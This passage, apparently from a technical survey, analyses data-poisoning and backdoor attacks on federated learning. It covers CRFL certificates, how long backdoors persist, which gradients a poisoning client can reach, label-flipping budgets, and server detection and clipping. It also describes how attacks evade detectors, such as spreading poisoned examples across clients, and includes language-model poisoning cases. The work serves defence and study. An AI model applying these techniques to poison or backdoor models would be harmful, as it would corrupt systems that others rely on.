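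Xie and colleagues turn this into a *certificate*, a proof that distortions up to a stated size cannot change a given prediction. In each round of their method, CRFL, the server averages the updates, scales the whole parameter vector down to length $\rho$ if it is longer, and adds independent Gaussian noise to every parameter. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, which no longer stands for the logistic function. Clients start the next round from the noisy model. After the last round, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, and each copy votes on the class of a test input.

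The noise hides small shifts. If two models are close together relative to the noise, their noisy copies have almost the same distribution, and so the votes are almost the same. Xie and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two Gaussians with the same noise and centres a distance $r$ apart is $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the leading class has a share $v_1$ of the votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the alteration cannot have changed the winner as long as the divergence is at most

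$$-\ln\!\big(1-(\sqrt{v_1}-\sqrt{v_2})^2\big).$$

Their MNIST experiment trains softmax regression with 20 clients of equal weight, one of them malicious. In round 10 that client alters 5 of the 100 examples in each batch with a pattern of size 0.1. It takes 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and multiplies its update by 10. The noise level is 0.01, and the clipping threshold in that round is 3, which gives $L = 4.12$. Then

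$$B_{\max} = 0.05 \times 4.12 \times 0.1 = 0.0206, \qquad 2\tau\eta B_{\max} = 0.00124 .$$

If the client has weight $1/20$ and scales its update by 10, the global model shifts by at most half of this, about 0.0006. The divergence is at most $0.00062^2/(2\times0.01^2)$, or about 0.002. The table also includes results for a client that distorts its inputs but does not scale its update, and results without the unnecessary factor of 2.

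| Client's scaling | Shift, original bound | Divergence | Shift without the factor 2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00062 | 0.0019 | 0.00031 | 0.00048 |
| 1 | 0.000062 | 0.000019 | 0.000031 | 0.0000048 |

These divergences are small compared with the limit when the vote is clear. If 70 per cent of the copies choose one class and 10 per cent the runner-up, the limit is 0.316. Under the original bound, the prediction has a *certified radius* of 1.29, meaning that no pattern up to that size could have changed it. Without scaling, the radius is 12.9. This covers every possible distortion of the client's altered inputs, because the analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, which can never be more than 2 apart. The guarantee is so strong because the client has little influence. It has a twentieth of the weight, and its 30 steps together are only as long as one step at a learning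 rate of 0.03.

The number of copies also limits the radius. The server estimates the vote shares from a sample, so it lowers the leader's share and raises the runner-up's by a safety margin, about 0.059 for 1,000 copies at an error rate of 0.001. Even a unanimous vote then allows a divergence of only 0.75, so no test image can have a radius above 2.0 with scaling 10.

### What the certificate leaves out

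$L$ does not cover the malicious client's false labels. Including them raises the bound on the shift from 0.00031 to 0.0014 and the divergence from 0.0005 to 0.009. This divergence is still far below the limit of 0.316 for the 70-to-10 vote, so in this setting the server could also have certified such predictions against false labels.

A more serious limitation is that the certificate covers the altered pixels inside a scaled update, but not the scaling itself. Xie and colleagues compare the attack with a hypothetical clean run in which the same client also multiplies its update by 10 because, they argue, scaling a clean update amounts to raising that client's learning rate. However, an honest client would not scale its update. Measured against an honest run, the global model also shifts by nine times the client's ordinary weighted update, which could add up to 0.019, about thirty times the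 certified shift. A shift of that size gives a divergence of 1.8, more than even a unanimous vote allows.

A smaller gap is that the weight vector can be slightly longer than the limit of 3. The client starts round 10 from a model that the server clipped to 2.9 in the previous round and then perturbed with noise. Noise of 0.01 across 7,840 weights has a total length of about 0.89, so the starting vector can be about 3.03 long, and local training can lengthen it slightly more. Correcting for this changes $L$ by only about 2 per cent.

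The proof also requires a convex loss, and all the experiments use softmax regression. A deep network would need the non-convex bound and a usable value of $L$. Xie and colleagues say it is an open question how to compute such constants efficiently for general networks.

### What the experiments certified

Xie and colleagues tested CRFL on MNIST, on EMNIST (handwritten digits and letters in 47 classes) and on Lending Club loan records divided among clients by US state. For each radius, they report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

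More training noise produced larger radii but lower accuracy. More malicious clients, a higher poisoned fraction or stronger scaling reduced the radii. More clients in total increased them, because each client then had less weight. Radii were much larger when the server used an averaging rule that gives outlying updates less weight. All these effects follow the formula. The results were similar on test images that carried the backdoor pattern.

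These experiments measure how much the method can certify, not how well attacks succeed.

### Whether clean rounds erase the effect

Xie and colleagues argue that clean training after the attack gradually removes its effect. In their theorem, each later round multiplies the bound on the divergence by

$$2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This factor is less than 1, so they conclude that the certified radius grows without limit as training continues.

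At $\rho/\sigma = 3/0.01 = 300$, the factor differs from 1 by roughly $10^{-19{,}500}$, so no feasible number of rounds would change the bound noticeably. In the experiments, longer training raised certified accuracy but not the largest certified radius. Exact arithmetic would give the same result, although Xie and colleagues attribute it to numerical problems in computing $\Phi$. Their clipping threshold also rises by 0.1 per round on MNIST, which brings the factors towards 1 so quickly that their product would stay above zero, and the radius would stay finite, even after infinitely many rounds.

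A smaller ratio $\rho/\sigma$ would make the factor useful, but it would require far more noise. At $\rho/\sigma = 3$ the factor is 0.9973, and 100 rounds would reduce the bound by about a quarter. With $\rho = 3$, that ratio requires noise of standard deviation 1 on each of 7,840 weights, so the noise vector would be about 30 times as long as the model's weight vector.

Another weakness of the contraction argument is that it concerns the distribution of models over all the noise that the server adds during training, whereas the votes come from noise around one finished model. A simpler argument avoids this problem for convex losses. If the clean and poisoned runs receive identical noise in every round, the noise cancels when their models are compared. Clean local steps, averaging and clipping never increase the distance between the two models, so the final models are no further apart than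 they were just after the attack, and the divergence of 0.0019 still applies. This argument does not prove that the effect fades.

In practice, the effect often fades. Xie and colleagues trained clean and attacked models side by side on MNIST, with attacks in round 20, 40 or 60, and found that the distance between the models decreased after the attack. Strong convexity would produce such a decrease even without noise. With $\mu = 1$ and their learning rate and step count, each clean round would multiply the distance by at most 0.97, so it would halve within about 23 rounds.

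### Where an effect can persist

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derive an approximate rule for the fading. Let $E_t$ be the difference between the global model without the attack and with it. If every client in round $t$ is honest, then

$$E_t \approx \sum_k p_k \Big[\prod_{s=0}^{\tau-1}\big(I-\eta H_k^s\big)\Big] E_{t-1},$$

where $p_k$ is client $k$'s weight in that round and $H_k^s$ is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss at local step $s$. Along a direction in which an honest client's loss curves upwards, training shrinks the effect. Where the loss is flat, $H_k^s E_{t-1}$ is zero and the effect stays the same.

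In a simple classifier, the honest clients' loss is flat with respect to the weights of a pixel that is black in all their images. A malicious client can change those weights by painting the pixel white. The honest clients' gradients for those weights are always zero, so their training never reverses the change unless they use weight decay or the server modifies the weights itself. The loss also flattens late in training, because the curvature of the softmax loss approaches zero for examples that the model classifies with confidence.

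Sun and colleagues tested the explanation on Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, five of them malicious. In an attack round, the five malicious clients trained partly on images with false labels, alongside five honest clients. After the first attack, the researchers' measure of $H E$ was 3.56, and the attack's effect disappeared quickly. After each of the nine later attacks, the measure was at most 0.07, and the effect lasted until the next attack. The effects lasted longer when the researchers added a term to the malicious clients' training to push the measure closer to zero. This result supports the explanation better than the correlation alone.

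In their proposed defence, honest clients add noise to parameters whose gradients barely change between steps. When the clients had similar data, this removed the effect of a single mislabelled image within one round and reduced accuracy by less than 5 per cent. With dissimilar data, it took up to five rounds. Clients that hold only a few classes train fewer of the parameters, which leaves more flat directions.

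Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, measured persistence after a much longer attack. For 300 rounds, a tenth of the clients poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each batch whenever the server selected them. Training then continued for another 300 rounds without attacks. Under plain averaging, a fixed pattern still fooled the model on more than half of the test images for 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), but for only 48 rounds on FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer). On FEMNIST, a backdoor based on unusual images instead of a pattern lasted 198 rounds. Dao and colleagues suggest that ordinary images seldom contradict what the model has learned from such unusual ones.

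Patterns that the attacker optimised against the model lasted for essentially the whole period on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence of a lasting change to the parameters, because such patterns already succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time before poisoning. A higher server learning rate made a fixed-pattern backdoor stronger during the attack, but clean updates removed it faster afterwards.

### Attacks repeated every round

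A data-poisoning client has no reason to stop after one round. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed minority of clients that replace the correct target words in a language model's training text but otherwise follow the protocol, so the damage accumulates over repeated rounds of averaging.

For a convex loss, each attacked round adds at most $p\tau\eta B_{\max}$ to the distance between the clean and poisoned global models. In the MNIST setting without scaling, this limit is 0.000031 per round. If $L$ stays at 4.12, then after 100 rounds the distance is at most 0.0031 and the divergence is at most 0.048. The bound on the divergence grows with the square of the number of rounds, so after about 400 rounds it would be too large to certify even a unanimous vote. Xie and colleagues prove their theorem for a single attacked round and only outline how to apply it repeatedly.

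*A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that CRFL, when tested against a stronger attack, could not certify any test input against a pattern larger than 0.0035. The certified radii increased with the number of clients but decreased with more training rounds, which the paper attributes to a more persistent attack. In the single-round theorem, by contrast, additional rounds can only help.

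Attacking more often does not necessarily make a backdoor last longer. *STAIN-FL* (2026) reports that the success rate of backdoors from continuous poisoning fell below 25 per cent 53 rounds after the attack ended, compared with 250 rounds for sparse poisoning.

For a non-convex loss, the bound soon becomes too large to be useful. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\beta = 10$ and $\tau = 30$, every round can multiply the existing distance by 17.4, so three rounds of clean training raise the bound on the distance caused by a single attack more than 5,000-fold. The experiments on fading backdoors suggest that such growth is rare in real models, but the smoothness constant alone cannot rule it out.

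With a strongly convex loss, the effect of a permanent attack levels off. Each round adds a new deviation while the clean part of training shrinks the old ones, and the distance between the two global models approaches a limit of at most

$$\frac{p\,B_{\max}}{\mu}.$$

The number of local steps and the learning rate affect how quickly the distance approaches this limit, but not the limit. In the mean-estimation example, $\mu = 1$ and $B_{\max} = (q/n)\|\delta\|$ when all the distortions are equal. The limit is then $p(q/n)\|\delta\|$, exactly how far the altered examples move the mean of all the clients' data.

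## Which gradients a client can produce by changing its data alone

The bounds so far limit how far altered data can move a gradient from its clean value, but they do not identify which vectors a client can upload. Unlike a Byzantine client, which can upload any vector, a data-poisoning client can upload only one that some permitted dataset produces.

Fix the parameters $\theta$ and let $\mathcal Z$ be the set of examples that the client may use. The gradients of single examples form the set

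$$\mathcal S(\theta) = \{\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x, y) : (x,y) \in \mathcal Z\},$$

and a client that may replace all $n$ of its examples can produce the averages

$$\mathcal R_n(\theta) = \Big\{\tfrac1n \sum_{i=1}^n g_i \;:\; g_i \in \mathcal S(\theta)\Big\}.$$

The gradients a client can produce by changing only its data form its *reachable set*, which shrinks as the limits on those changes tighten. If the client may alter only $q$ of its $n$ examples, the other $n-q$ gradients stay fixed, and the client controls only the part of the average with weight $q/n$. If it must also keep its labels and move each input by at most $\varepsilon$, every reachable average lies within $(q/n)L\varepsilon$ of the clean one. Under FedAvg, the same limits apply at each local step, with a new $\theta$ each time.

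### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression predicts $w\cdot x$ and has the loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$, so its gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x$. A client that can freely choose inputs and labels can produce any gradient $v$ with one example. Setting $x = v$ and $y = w\cdot v - 1$ makes the error 1 and the gradient $v$. This still works when clean examples are included in the average, because the altered example can also cancel their gradients, but its own gradient then has to grow with the number of examples averaged, $n$.

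Fixing the label removes much of this freedom. Let $t = w\cdot x$ be the prediction. The gradient's product with the weights is then

$$w\cdot g = t(t-y) \ge -\tfrac14 y^2,$$

however large the input. A training step moves the weights by $-\eta g$, so a negative $w\cdot g$ pushes them further out in the direction they already point. With its label fixed, an example can push the weights back or sideways as hard as the client likes, but outwards only a little.

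In logistic regression the limit holds even if the client also chooses the labels. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that

$$w\cdot g \ge -0.278$$

for every dataset. The reason is that the loss has little left to gain on an example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence. The earlier example with $w=(1,2)$, $x=(1,0)$ and $y=1$ has $w\cdot g = -0.269$, which is almost at the limit. A Byzantine client could upload $-100w$, for which the product is $-500$.

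The client can produce any gradient in this half-space with a single example. It sets the score to get the required $w\cdot g$, and can then choose the part of the input perpendicular to $w$ freely, because that part does not affect the score.

The half-space also restricts which models a client can hold in place. If one client has a twentieth of the weight under FedSGD, the global model stops moving at $w$ only if that client's gradient equals $-19$ times the honest clients' average gradient there. This is impossible if the honest average has an inner product with $w$ above $0.278/19 \approx 0.015$. A Byzantine client of the same weight could hold the model at any $w$, and a data-poisoning client could in principle do the same if it added enough fabricated examples to raise its weight.

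Lu and colleagues study the corresponding question for training on pooled data. They show that if the ratio of poisoned to clean examples is below a threshold, no poisoned data can make the target model a point where training stops. For five target models, made by directly overwriting the parameters of trained classifiers, they estimated thresholds between 0.98 and 2.48 poisoned examples per clean one. Poisoned data that cannot produce the target model can still reduce accuracy. With 3 per cent poisoned data, logistic regression on MNIST lost about 23 percentage points of accuracy, or 11 when the poisoned images had to stay within the clean images' range of values.

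### Limits in softmax models and deeper layers

In softmax regression with inputs of length at most $R$, each single-example gradient $x(P-Y)^\top$ has length at most $\sqrt2R$. The client uploads an average of these gradients, which cannot be longer than the longest of them, so the same limit holds for the upload with any labels and any number of examples. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a bound of this kind to distinguish clients with false labels from Byzantine clients, and derives a different learning error for the clients with false labels.

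The reachable gradients fill only part of this ball. The entries of $P$ sum to 1, as do those of $Y$, so the entries of $P-Y$ sum to zero. For each input entry, the gradients of its weights therefore sum to zero across the classes. The sketch classifier has 1,281 parameters per class, counting the bias, so there are 1,281 such conditions. With ten classes, the full gradient has 12,810 dimensions, but whatever the clients draw, their gradients stay in a subspace of 11,529.

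A similar half-space constraint applies to the last layer of any network with a softmax output, whatever the earlier layers compute. Lu and colleagues prove that for ten classes, the product of this layer's weights with their gradient never falls below about $-1.10$. For a whole network, this is only a necessary condition, so a vector that satisfies it may still be unreachable.

When the client has few examples, the rank of a hidden layer's gradient is also limited. In a fully connected layer, each example contributes one product $e\,a^\top$ of an error signal $e$ and a layer input $a$, and a sum of $n$ such products has *rank* at most $n$. With a batch of 128, the gradient of a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs therefore has rank at most 128, while almost every matrix of that size has rank 1,000. The matrices of rank at most 128 form a set of about 240,000 dimensions in a space of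 a million. In the sketch classifier's last layer, which has only ten outputs, nine examples are enough to make the rank limit irrelevant. The limit is also looser for convolutional layers and transformers, where one example contributes a product for every position in the image or text, and for FedAvg, where the upload adds up gradients from many steps.

Comparing the number of pixel values with the number of parameters gives a cruder limit for the whole model. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) note in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a client only 3,072 numbers to choose, far fewer than the parameters of most deep networks. If a model has a million parameters, the gradients a client can produce with fewer than 326 such images cannot fill any full-dimensional region of gradient space, whatever pixel values it chooses.

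### What averaging adds

The average of several examples' gradients can be a vector that no single example produces. In Katende's one-unit network, an input between 0.999 and 1.001 gives a bias gradient of about $-1$ if it is above 1 and 0 otherwise. Ten such inputs, three of them above 1, give an average of about $-0.3$. With enough examples, the average can come close to any value in the interval $[-1,0]$ from the earlier calculation, whereas a single example gives only values at or near its ends.

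In general, averages fill out the *convex hull* of $\mathcal S(\theta)$, the set of all weighted averages of its members. A client with $n$ examples can only use weights that are multiples of $1/n$, but if no single-example gradient is longer than $G$, it can still come within $G/\sqrt n$ of any point in the hull. Each such point is a weighted average of some gradients. If $n$ of these are drawn independently, with the weights as probabilities, the expected squared distance from their mean to the point is at most $G^2/n$, so at least one possible draw has a mean within $G/\sqrt n$ of it. For softmax regression with inputs of length 1, 200 examples are enough to come within 0.1 of any point in the hull, however many parameters the model has.

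If a client controls only $q$ of its $n$ examples, the gradients it can produce lie in a copy of the hull scaled by $q/n$ and shifted by the contribution of its clean gradients.

### The equivalence theorem

Given these limits, a theorem that data poisoning can match gradient attacks is surprising. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove one for *personalised* federated learning, where each client keeps a model of its own alongside the global model. If $\theta$ is the global model and $\phi_k$ is client $k$'s local model, the system minimises

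$$\sum_k \Big[ F_k(\phi_k) + \lambda\|\theta-\phi_k\|_2^2 \Big].$$

Here $F_k$ is the loss on client $k$'s data, and the other term pulls the local model $\phi_k$ and the global model $\theta$ together. Client $k$ uploads the derivative of that other term with respect to $\theta$, which is $2\lambda(\theta-\phi_k)$, not a gradient of the training loss at $\theta$. The data affect the upload only through $\phi_k$, and for any vector there is a value of $\phi_k$ that makes the upload equal to that vector.

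The theorem has five premises:

- *Learnability.* A client with enough honest data recovers its preferred model. More exactly, for any preferred model, any tolerance and any fixed data from the other clients, there is a number of examples after which the local model lies within the tolerance with probability as close to 1 as one likes. The paper names this local PAC\* learning, after "probably approximately correct"; the asterisk signals that it ignores computing time.
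- *Convexity.* Every client's loss is convex.
- *Constant learning rate.* The server uses the same step length in every round.
- *Convergence.* The malicious client's uploads settle towards a limit, and the global model settles at the client's target.
- *Regularisation.* The term linking the models is the squared distance above, the plain distance, or a smoothed version of it.

Under these conditions, a malicious client can drive the global model to a target with a converging sequence of uploads if and only if it can choose datasets that put the system's optimum arbitrarily close to that target.

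The proof uses an intermediate attacker, who fixes a false local model and otherwise follows the protocol. Since the malicious uploads converge, there is a fixed local model whose upload at the target nearly equals their limit. The combined loss is strongly convex near the target, so fixing this local model puts the global optimum close to the target. By learnability, honest training on enough data consistent with the false local model produces a model close to it, and a continuity argument shows that a small error in the local model causes only a small error in the global one. The converse is easier to prove, because if a dataset leads the client to some local model, fixing that model by hand leaves the global optimum unchanged.

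Farhadkhani and colleagues prove learnability for linear regression with squared loss and for logistic regression, provided the inputs vary in every direction and the labels follow the preferred model with suitable noise. Deep networks generally do not satisfy learnability. Swapping two hidden neurons changes the parameters without changing the network's function, so the data cannot determine a unique set of preferred parameters. The theory applies to the last layer if the other layers are fixed, but the client must then be able to create inputs with whatever features it needs. In their last-layer test, on a network for small colour photographs, Farhadkhani and colleagues supplied feature vectors directly, and they acknowledge that this is not quite data poisoning.

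The theorem compares where training ends, not the uploads the client sends along the way. It does not cover a Byzantine client whose uploads never converge, and it does not imply that either attack succeeds. When the plain distance replaces the squared distance, every permissible upload has length at most $\lambda$, and the gradient attack that succeeded against the squared version on MNIST failed.

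### Why the amount of data matters

The theorem covers logistic regression, where no dataset can produce an averaged gradient with $w\cdot g$ below $-0.278$. The two results are compatible because Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the loss over a client's examples instead of averaging it. At the optimum of the local model, the upload equals the summed gradient at $\phi_k$, apart from a penalty on large weights that does not affect the inequality below. Applying the half-space limit to each of the client's $n_k$ examples gives

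$$\phi_k\cdot 2\lambda(\theta-\phi_k) \ge -0.278\,n_k .$$

As the client adds examples, this condition becomes weaker and eventually permits any upload. If $F_k$ were an average, the right side would stay at $-0.278$ and many uploads would remain impossible. The number of examples needed grows with the squared length of the local model, so a false model ten times as long can need a hundred times as much data.

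The paper defends the sum on other grounds: under an average, a client with 60,000 examples would have no more influence than a client with ten. Standard FedAvg also gives larger clients more weight, through $n_k/N$. The proof relies on a client gaining influence from having more examples, and a server limits this if it caps the example counts or weights all clients equally.

In linear regression, the client needs only one example, as in the direct calculation, and Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this for the personalised system as well. The example has to be extreme, with an input that grows in proportion to the number of clients and a label that grows in proportion to the square of that number. If the client keeps the inputs at an ordinary size, the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the number of clients.

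In their MNIST experiment, ten honest clients held 6,000 images each and one malicious client supplied 2,000, or 3.3 per cent of the honest total. The malicious client knew the successive global models, the learning rates and the model it wanted, but not the other clients' data. It made a linear classifier label each digit as the next one up. The poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range. With two honest clients, a version using valid pixel values also worked but needed far more data. Because convergence was slow, the researchers started training close to the expected end point, so the experiment confirms where the optimum lies but does not show how many rounds an attack would take.

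### Deep networks

Bouaziz and colleagues tested whether altered data can produce gradients that resemble malicious ones when the loss is not convex. They trained a small convolutional network and a small vision transformer (a transformer applied to patches of an image) on CIFAR-10, adding poisoned images to every batch. For each batch, the attacker chose a malicious gradient and searched for images and labels whose average gradient resembled it, although such images might not exist.

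The attacker knew the current weights, the optimiser and the server's averaging rule. It did not see the clean batch, but it had other data from the same distribution. It could also compute new poisoned images at every step. A federated client receives the current weights and can use its own data as the sample from that distribution. Constant access is harder to assume, because in a system with millions of phones a given client rarely takes part.

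With plain gradient descent and plain averaging, poisoning 1 per cent of each batch made training diverge in three of four runs, which left the network no better than guessing. Every poisoned image had valid pixel values. The attacker tried to imitate three malicious gradients, and only one of them had this effect at 1 per cent. Imitating either of the other two slowed training slightly at most.

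The result depended heavily on the optimiser. Adam rescales the averaged gradient before each step, so one bad batch cannot change the model as much. The table gives the convolutional network's best validation accuracy under Adam for the malicious gradient that caused the divergence under plain gradient descent. The attacker either uploaded this gradient directly or could only imitate it with images. Random guessing would score 10 per cent.

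| Poisoned share of batch | Accuracy with uploaded gradients (%) | Accuracy with poisoned images (%) | Epoch of best accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 67.1 | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2 | 66.3 | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3 | 66.3 | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1 | 65.7 | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 62.1 | 22 |

A Byzantine attacker with 1 per cent of the batch destroyed the model, while a data-poisoning attacker with 20 per cent lowered its performance by five percentage points and delayed training. Imitating one of the other two gradients did slightly more harm at 20 per cent, lowering performance by about six points. The two kinds of attack were therefore not equivalent in this experiment, although data poisoning can sometimes do as much harm as forged gradients in a deep network. The transformer was also vulnerable, but less so and only when a larger share of the data was poisoned.

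Bouaziz and colleagues also tested the attack with inputs that could be arbitrary numbers, any valid image, or only images very close to a real one (with the total pixel change limited to 32/255). Each tighter restriction made the attack less effective, as expected, since it left the attacker fewer reachable gradients.

### Flipping labels on a budget

A client that may change only its labels can produce finitely many gradients. In a batch of 64 images with ten classes, there are about 30.5 million ways to change up to three labels. The resulting gradients are a sparse set of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each flip moves the averaged gradient of softmax regression by only $\sqrt2\,\|x\|/64$.

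*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how much harm a client can do if it can only flip labels. The attacker has access to a fraction $k$ of each batch and may flip at most a fraction $b$ of the labels in that fraction, so at most $kb$ of all labels are false. It cannot change the inputs or add examples, but it sees the model and the gradients in every round and can choose new flips each time.

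In softmax regression, each flip shifts the averaged gradient by a fixed amount regardless of the other flips, so El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi could prove which flips within the budget turn the averaged gradient furthest against the clean one. The proof covers one round with plain averaging. Choosing the most damaging flips in each round may not do the most damage over a whole training run, and they leave that problem open.

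On MNIST and CIFAR-10, with every image scaled to length 1, the chosen label flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. The drop in accuracy was measurable even when only 5 per cent of all labels were false. The chosen flips also harmed a two-layer network, for which the proof does not hold. The malicious gradients were on average only 0.04 to 2.8 per cent longer than honest ones.

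In a test on images of zeros and ones, wide access with few flips did more damage than narrow access with many for the same total $kb$. A larger pool contains more examples whose labels are worth flipping. In federated learning, a single client can access only its own share of the data, so an attacker would need to control many clients, or a labelling tool they all use, to get wide access.

The same point qualifies the comparison in the paper's title. In some tests with robust averaging rules, label flips came close to a well-known gradient attack, but the comparison sets the share of false labels equal to the share of malicious clients. With $k = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, the attacker can access half the data while 5 per cent of the labels are false.

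### Between small distortions and free data

The bound $(q/n)L\|\delta\|$ limits the effect of data poisoning, which is consistent with the equivalence theorem's result that poisoning can steer the model anywhere a converging gradient attack can, because the two apply to different clients. The bound assumes that only the inputs change, while the number of examples, the labels and the altered fraction stay fixed. The theorem lets the client submit as many examples as it likes, with any labels, and they don't have to resemble a clean dataset. For logistic regression, the proof needs only enough ordinary inputs with labels that follow the false model.

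The bound also gives a minimum for the distortion needed to produce a required change in the gradient. For softmax regression with clean inputs of length 1 and weights of norm 3, the constant is $L = 2.91$. To move its averaged gradient by a distance of 1 without changing labels, a client would have to distort its inputs by at least 0.34 on average. If it could alter only a twentieth of them, the distortion to those inputs would have to average at least 6.9, nearly seven times the inputs' original length, which would leave them with little in common with the originals.

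These are minimum requirements, and a distortion of that size might still not produce the desired gradient. The uncertainty is much greater for deep networks. Interval methods give an outer bound on the set of reachable gradients, but the bound is usually much larger than the set itself. A successful attack identifies only a few gradients inside the set. No practical method can determine whether any other gradient within the bound is reachable, except in models small enough to solve exactly.

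This makes the failures hard to interpret. Under Adam, images that reproduce the malicious gradient may not exist, or the search may have missed them. A better search could narrow the gap between the two columns of accuracies, but proving that part of the gap cannot be closed would require a tighter outer bound.

It is also unknown how much of the damage depends on choosing new data in every round. Bouaziz and colleagues and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi both let the attacker do this, and Bouaziz and colleagues leave for future work the case where the attacker has fewer chances. A client that had to fix its dataset before training would need one set of examples whose gradients served its purpose at every $\theta_t$. The equivalence theorem guarantees such a dataset only for convex losses, and it sets no limit on the dataset's size.

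## What the server can detect or clip

The server can measure an upload's length, its direction and its distance from other uploads. It cannot measure the deviation $B$, because it receives only the sum $\tilde g = g + B$, where $g$ is the client's clean gradient. A bound on $\|B\|$ limits how much altered data can change the upload's length, direction and distance from other uploads.

### Length and angle

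By the triangle inequality, the length changes by at most the length of the deviation:

$$\big|\,\|\tilde g\| - \|g\|\,\big| \le \|B\| .$$

The same limit applies to the upload's distance from any fixed vector, such as another client's upload.

For the angle, picture a ball of radius $\|B\|$ around the tip of $g$. The altered gradient ends somewhere in this ball. If $B$ is shorter than $g$, the origin lies outside the ball, and the line from the origin that leans furthest from $g$ just touches the ball's surface. That line, the radius and $g$ form a right-angled triangle with $g$ as its longest side, so the angle $\varphi$ between the clean and altered gradients satisfies

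$$\varphi \le \arcsin\frac{\|B\|}{\|g\|} .$$

If $B$ is longer than $g$, the altered gradient can point in any direction. This can easily happen late in training, when clean gradients are close to zero.

In the logistic example with ten distorted copies out of 100, the gradient moves from $(-0.269, 0)$ to $(-0.292, 0.025)$. Its length grows by 0.024, within the limit of 0.034, and it turns by 4.9 degrees, within the limit of 7.3. No deviation reaches both limits at once, because the largest change in length requires $B$ to be parallel to $g$, which leaves the direction unchanged. Under FedAvg, the same formulas hold with the update $u_k$ in place of $g$ and the update deviation $\Delta$ in place of $B$.

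### The spread among honest clients

An honest client whose data really contained 90 inputs of $(1,0)$ and ten of $(1,-0.5)$, all labeled 1, would also upload the gradient $(-0.292, 0.025)$, so no test on the upload can distinguish the two clients.

At best, then, the server can judge how unusual an upload is. Suppose the honest gradients follow a normal distribution along the direction of $B$, with standard deviation $s$, and the server knows that direction. Altering the data shifts a client's gradient by $\|B\|$ in that direction. If the server sets its threshold to flag 5 per cent of honest clients, it catches a share $\Phi(\|B\|/s - 1.645)$ of the malicious ones, and no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more.

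| Deviation as a multiple of the honest spread, $\lVert B\rVert/s$ | Malicious clients caught (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 91 |

If ten of 1,000 clients are malicious and each has a deviation equal to the spread, this server would exclude two or three of the ten and about fifty honest clients. Those fifty are the clients whose data differ most from everyone else's, so the model loses examples that other clients may not have.

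Tests on length, total distance or overall angle usually do worse because they reduce thousands of coordinates to one number. Suppose a client's honest gradient is at a distance of 1 from the mean of all clients' gradients. If the client adds a deviation of length 0.1 perpendicular to the line between them, the distance grows only to 1.005.

Detection depends on the spread along $B$, which can be much smaller than the total spread. In the extreme case, a pixel is black in every honest image and the spread for its first-layer weights is zero, so a server that checked those coordinates would detect even a tiny deviation. But the server would need to know which coordinates to check, and it would also flag an honest client whose drawing had a stray pen mark at that pixel.

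Small deviations in a constant direction can also accumulate. Over $T$ rounds, random variation between batches partly cancels, so its sum grows with $\sqrt T$, while the sum of a constant deviation grows with $T$. If the deviation is one-tenth the size of the batch variation, the two sums are equal after 100 rounds, and the deviation's is ten times larger after 10,000. This applies where the loss is flat; where it curves upwards, honest training pulls the model back and the shift levels off. A server that recognised returning clients could remove the batch variation by averaging each client's uploads over many rounds. Lasting differences between clients would remain, whether they came from altered data or from a client that simply draws many suns.

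An adversary can also make each deviation smaller by spreading the altered examples over more clients. Distributing one client's altered examples evenly over twenty clients of equal size makes each deviation about a twentieth as long, but still shifts the global average by about the same amount. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a paper on training language models to follow instructions, reports that an existing detector, FreqFed, was highly effective against backdoors from malicious clients but had limited effect when the poisoned examples were scattered widely across clients.

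### Clipping uploads

A server that cannot tell malicious uploads from unusual ones can still limit all of them. With *update clipping*, it replaces each upload $u_k$ by

$$u_k \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\|u_k\|}\Big).$$

A client with weight $p$ then contributes a vector of length at most $pC$ to the average, whatever its data, labels or scaling factor.

In the logistic example under FedSGD, the clean upload has length 0.269 and the altered one 0.293. Clipping at $C = 0.3$ changes neither, so the full deviation enters the average. At $C = 0.28$, the server shortens only the altered upload, and the length of the difference between them falls from 0.034 to 0.026. At $C = 0.1$, it shortens both, and the length of the difference falls to 0.0085. The angle between them is still 4.9 degrees because clipping doesn't change a vector's direction.

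Clipping is much more effective against scaling. If the client multiplied its altered upload by 10, the upload's length would be 2.93, and a clipping threshold of 0.3 would remove almost all of the added length.

Clipping also reduces the influence of honest clients with unusual data, because the model fits their examples badly and their gradients are large. Suppose nine clients upload 0.1 for a parameter and a tenth uploads 1. Clipping each upload at 0.2 lowers the average from 0.19 to 0.11 and cuts the tenth client's contribution to a fifth of what it was.

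### How noise turns the cap into a certificate

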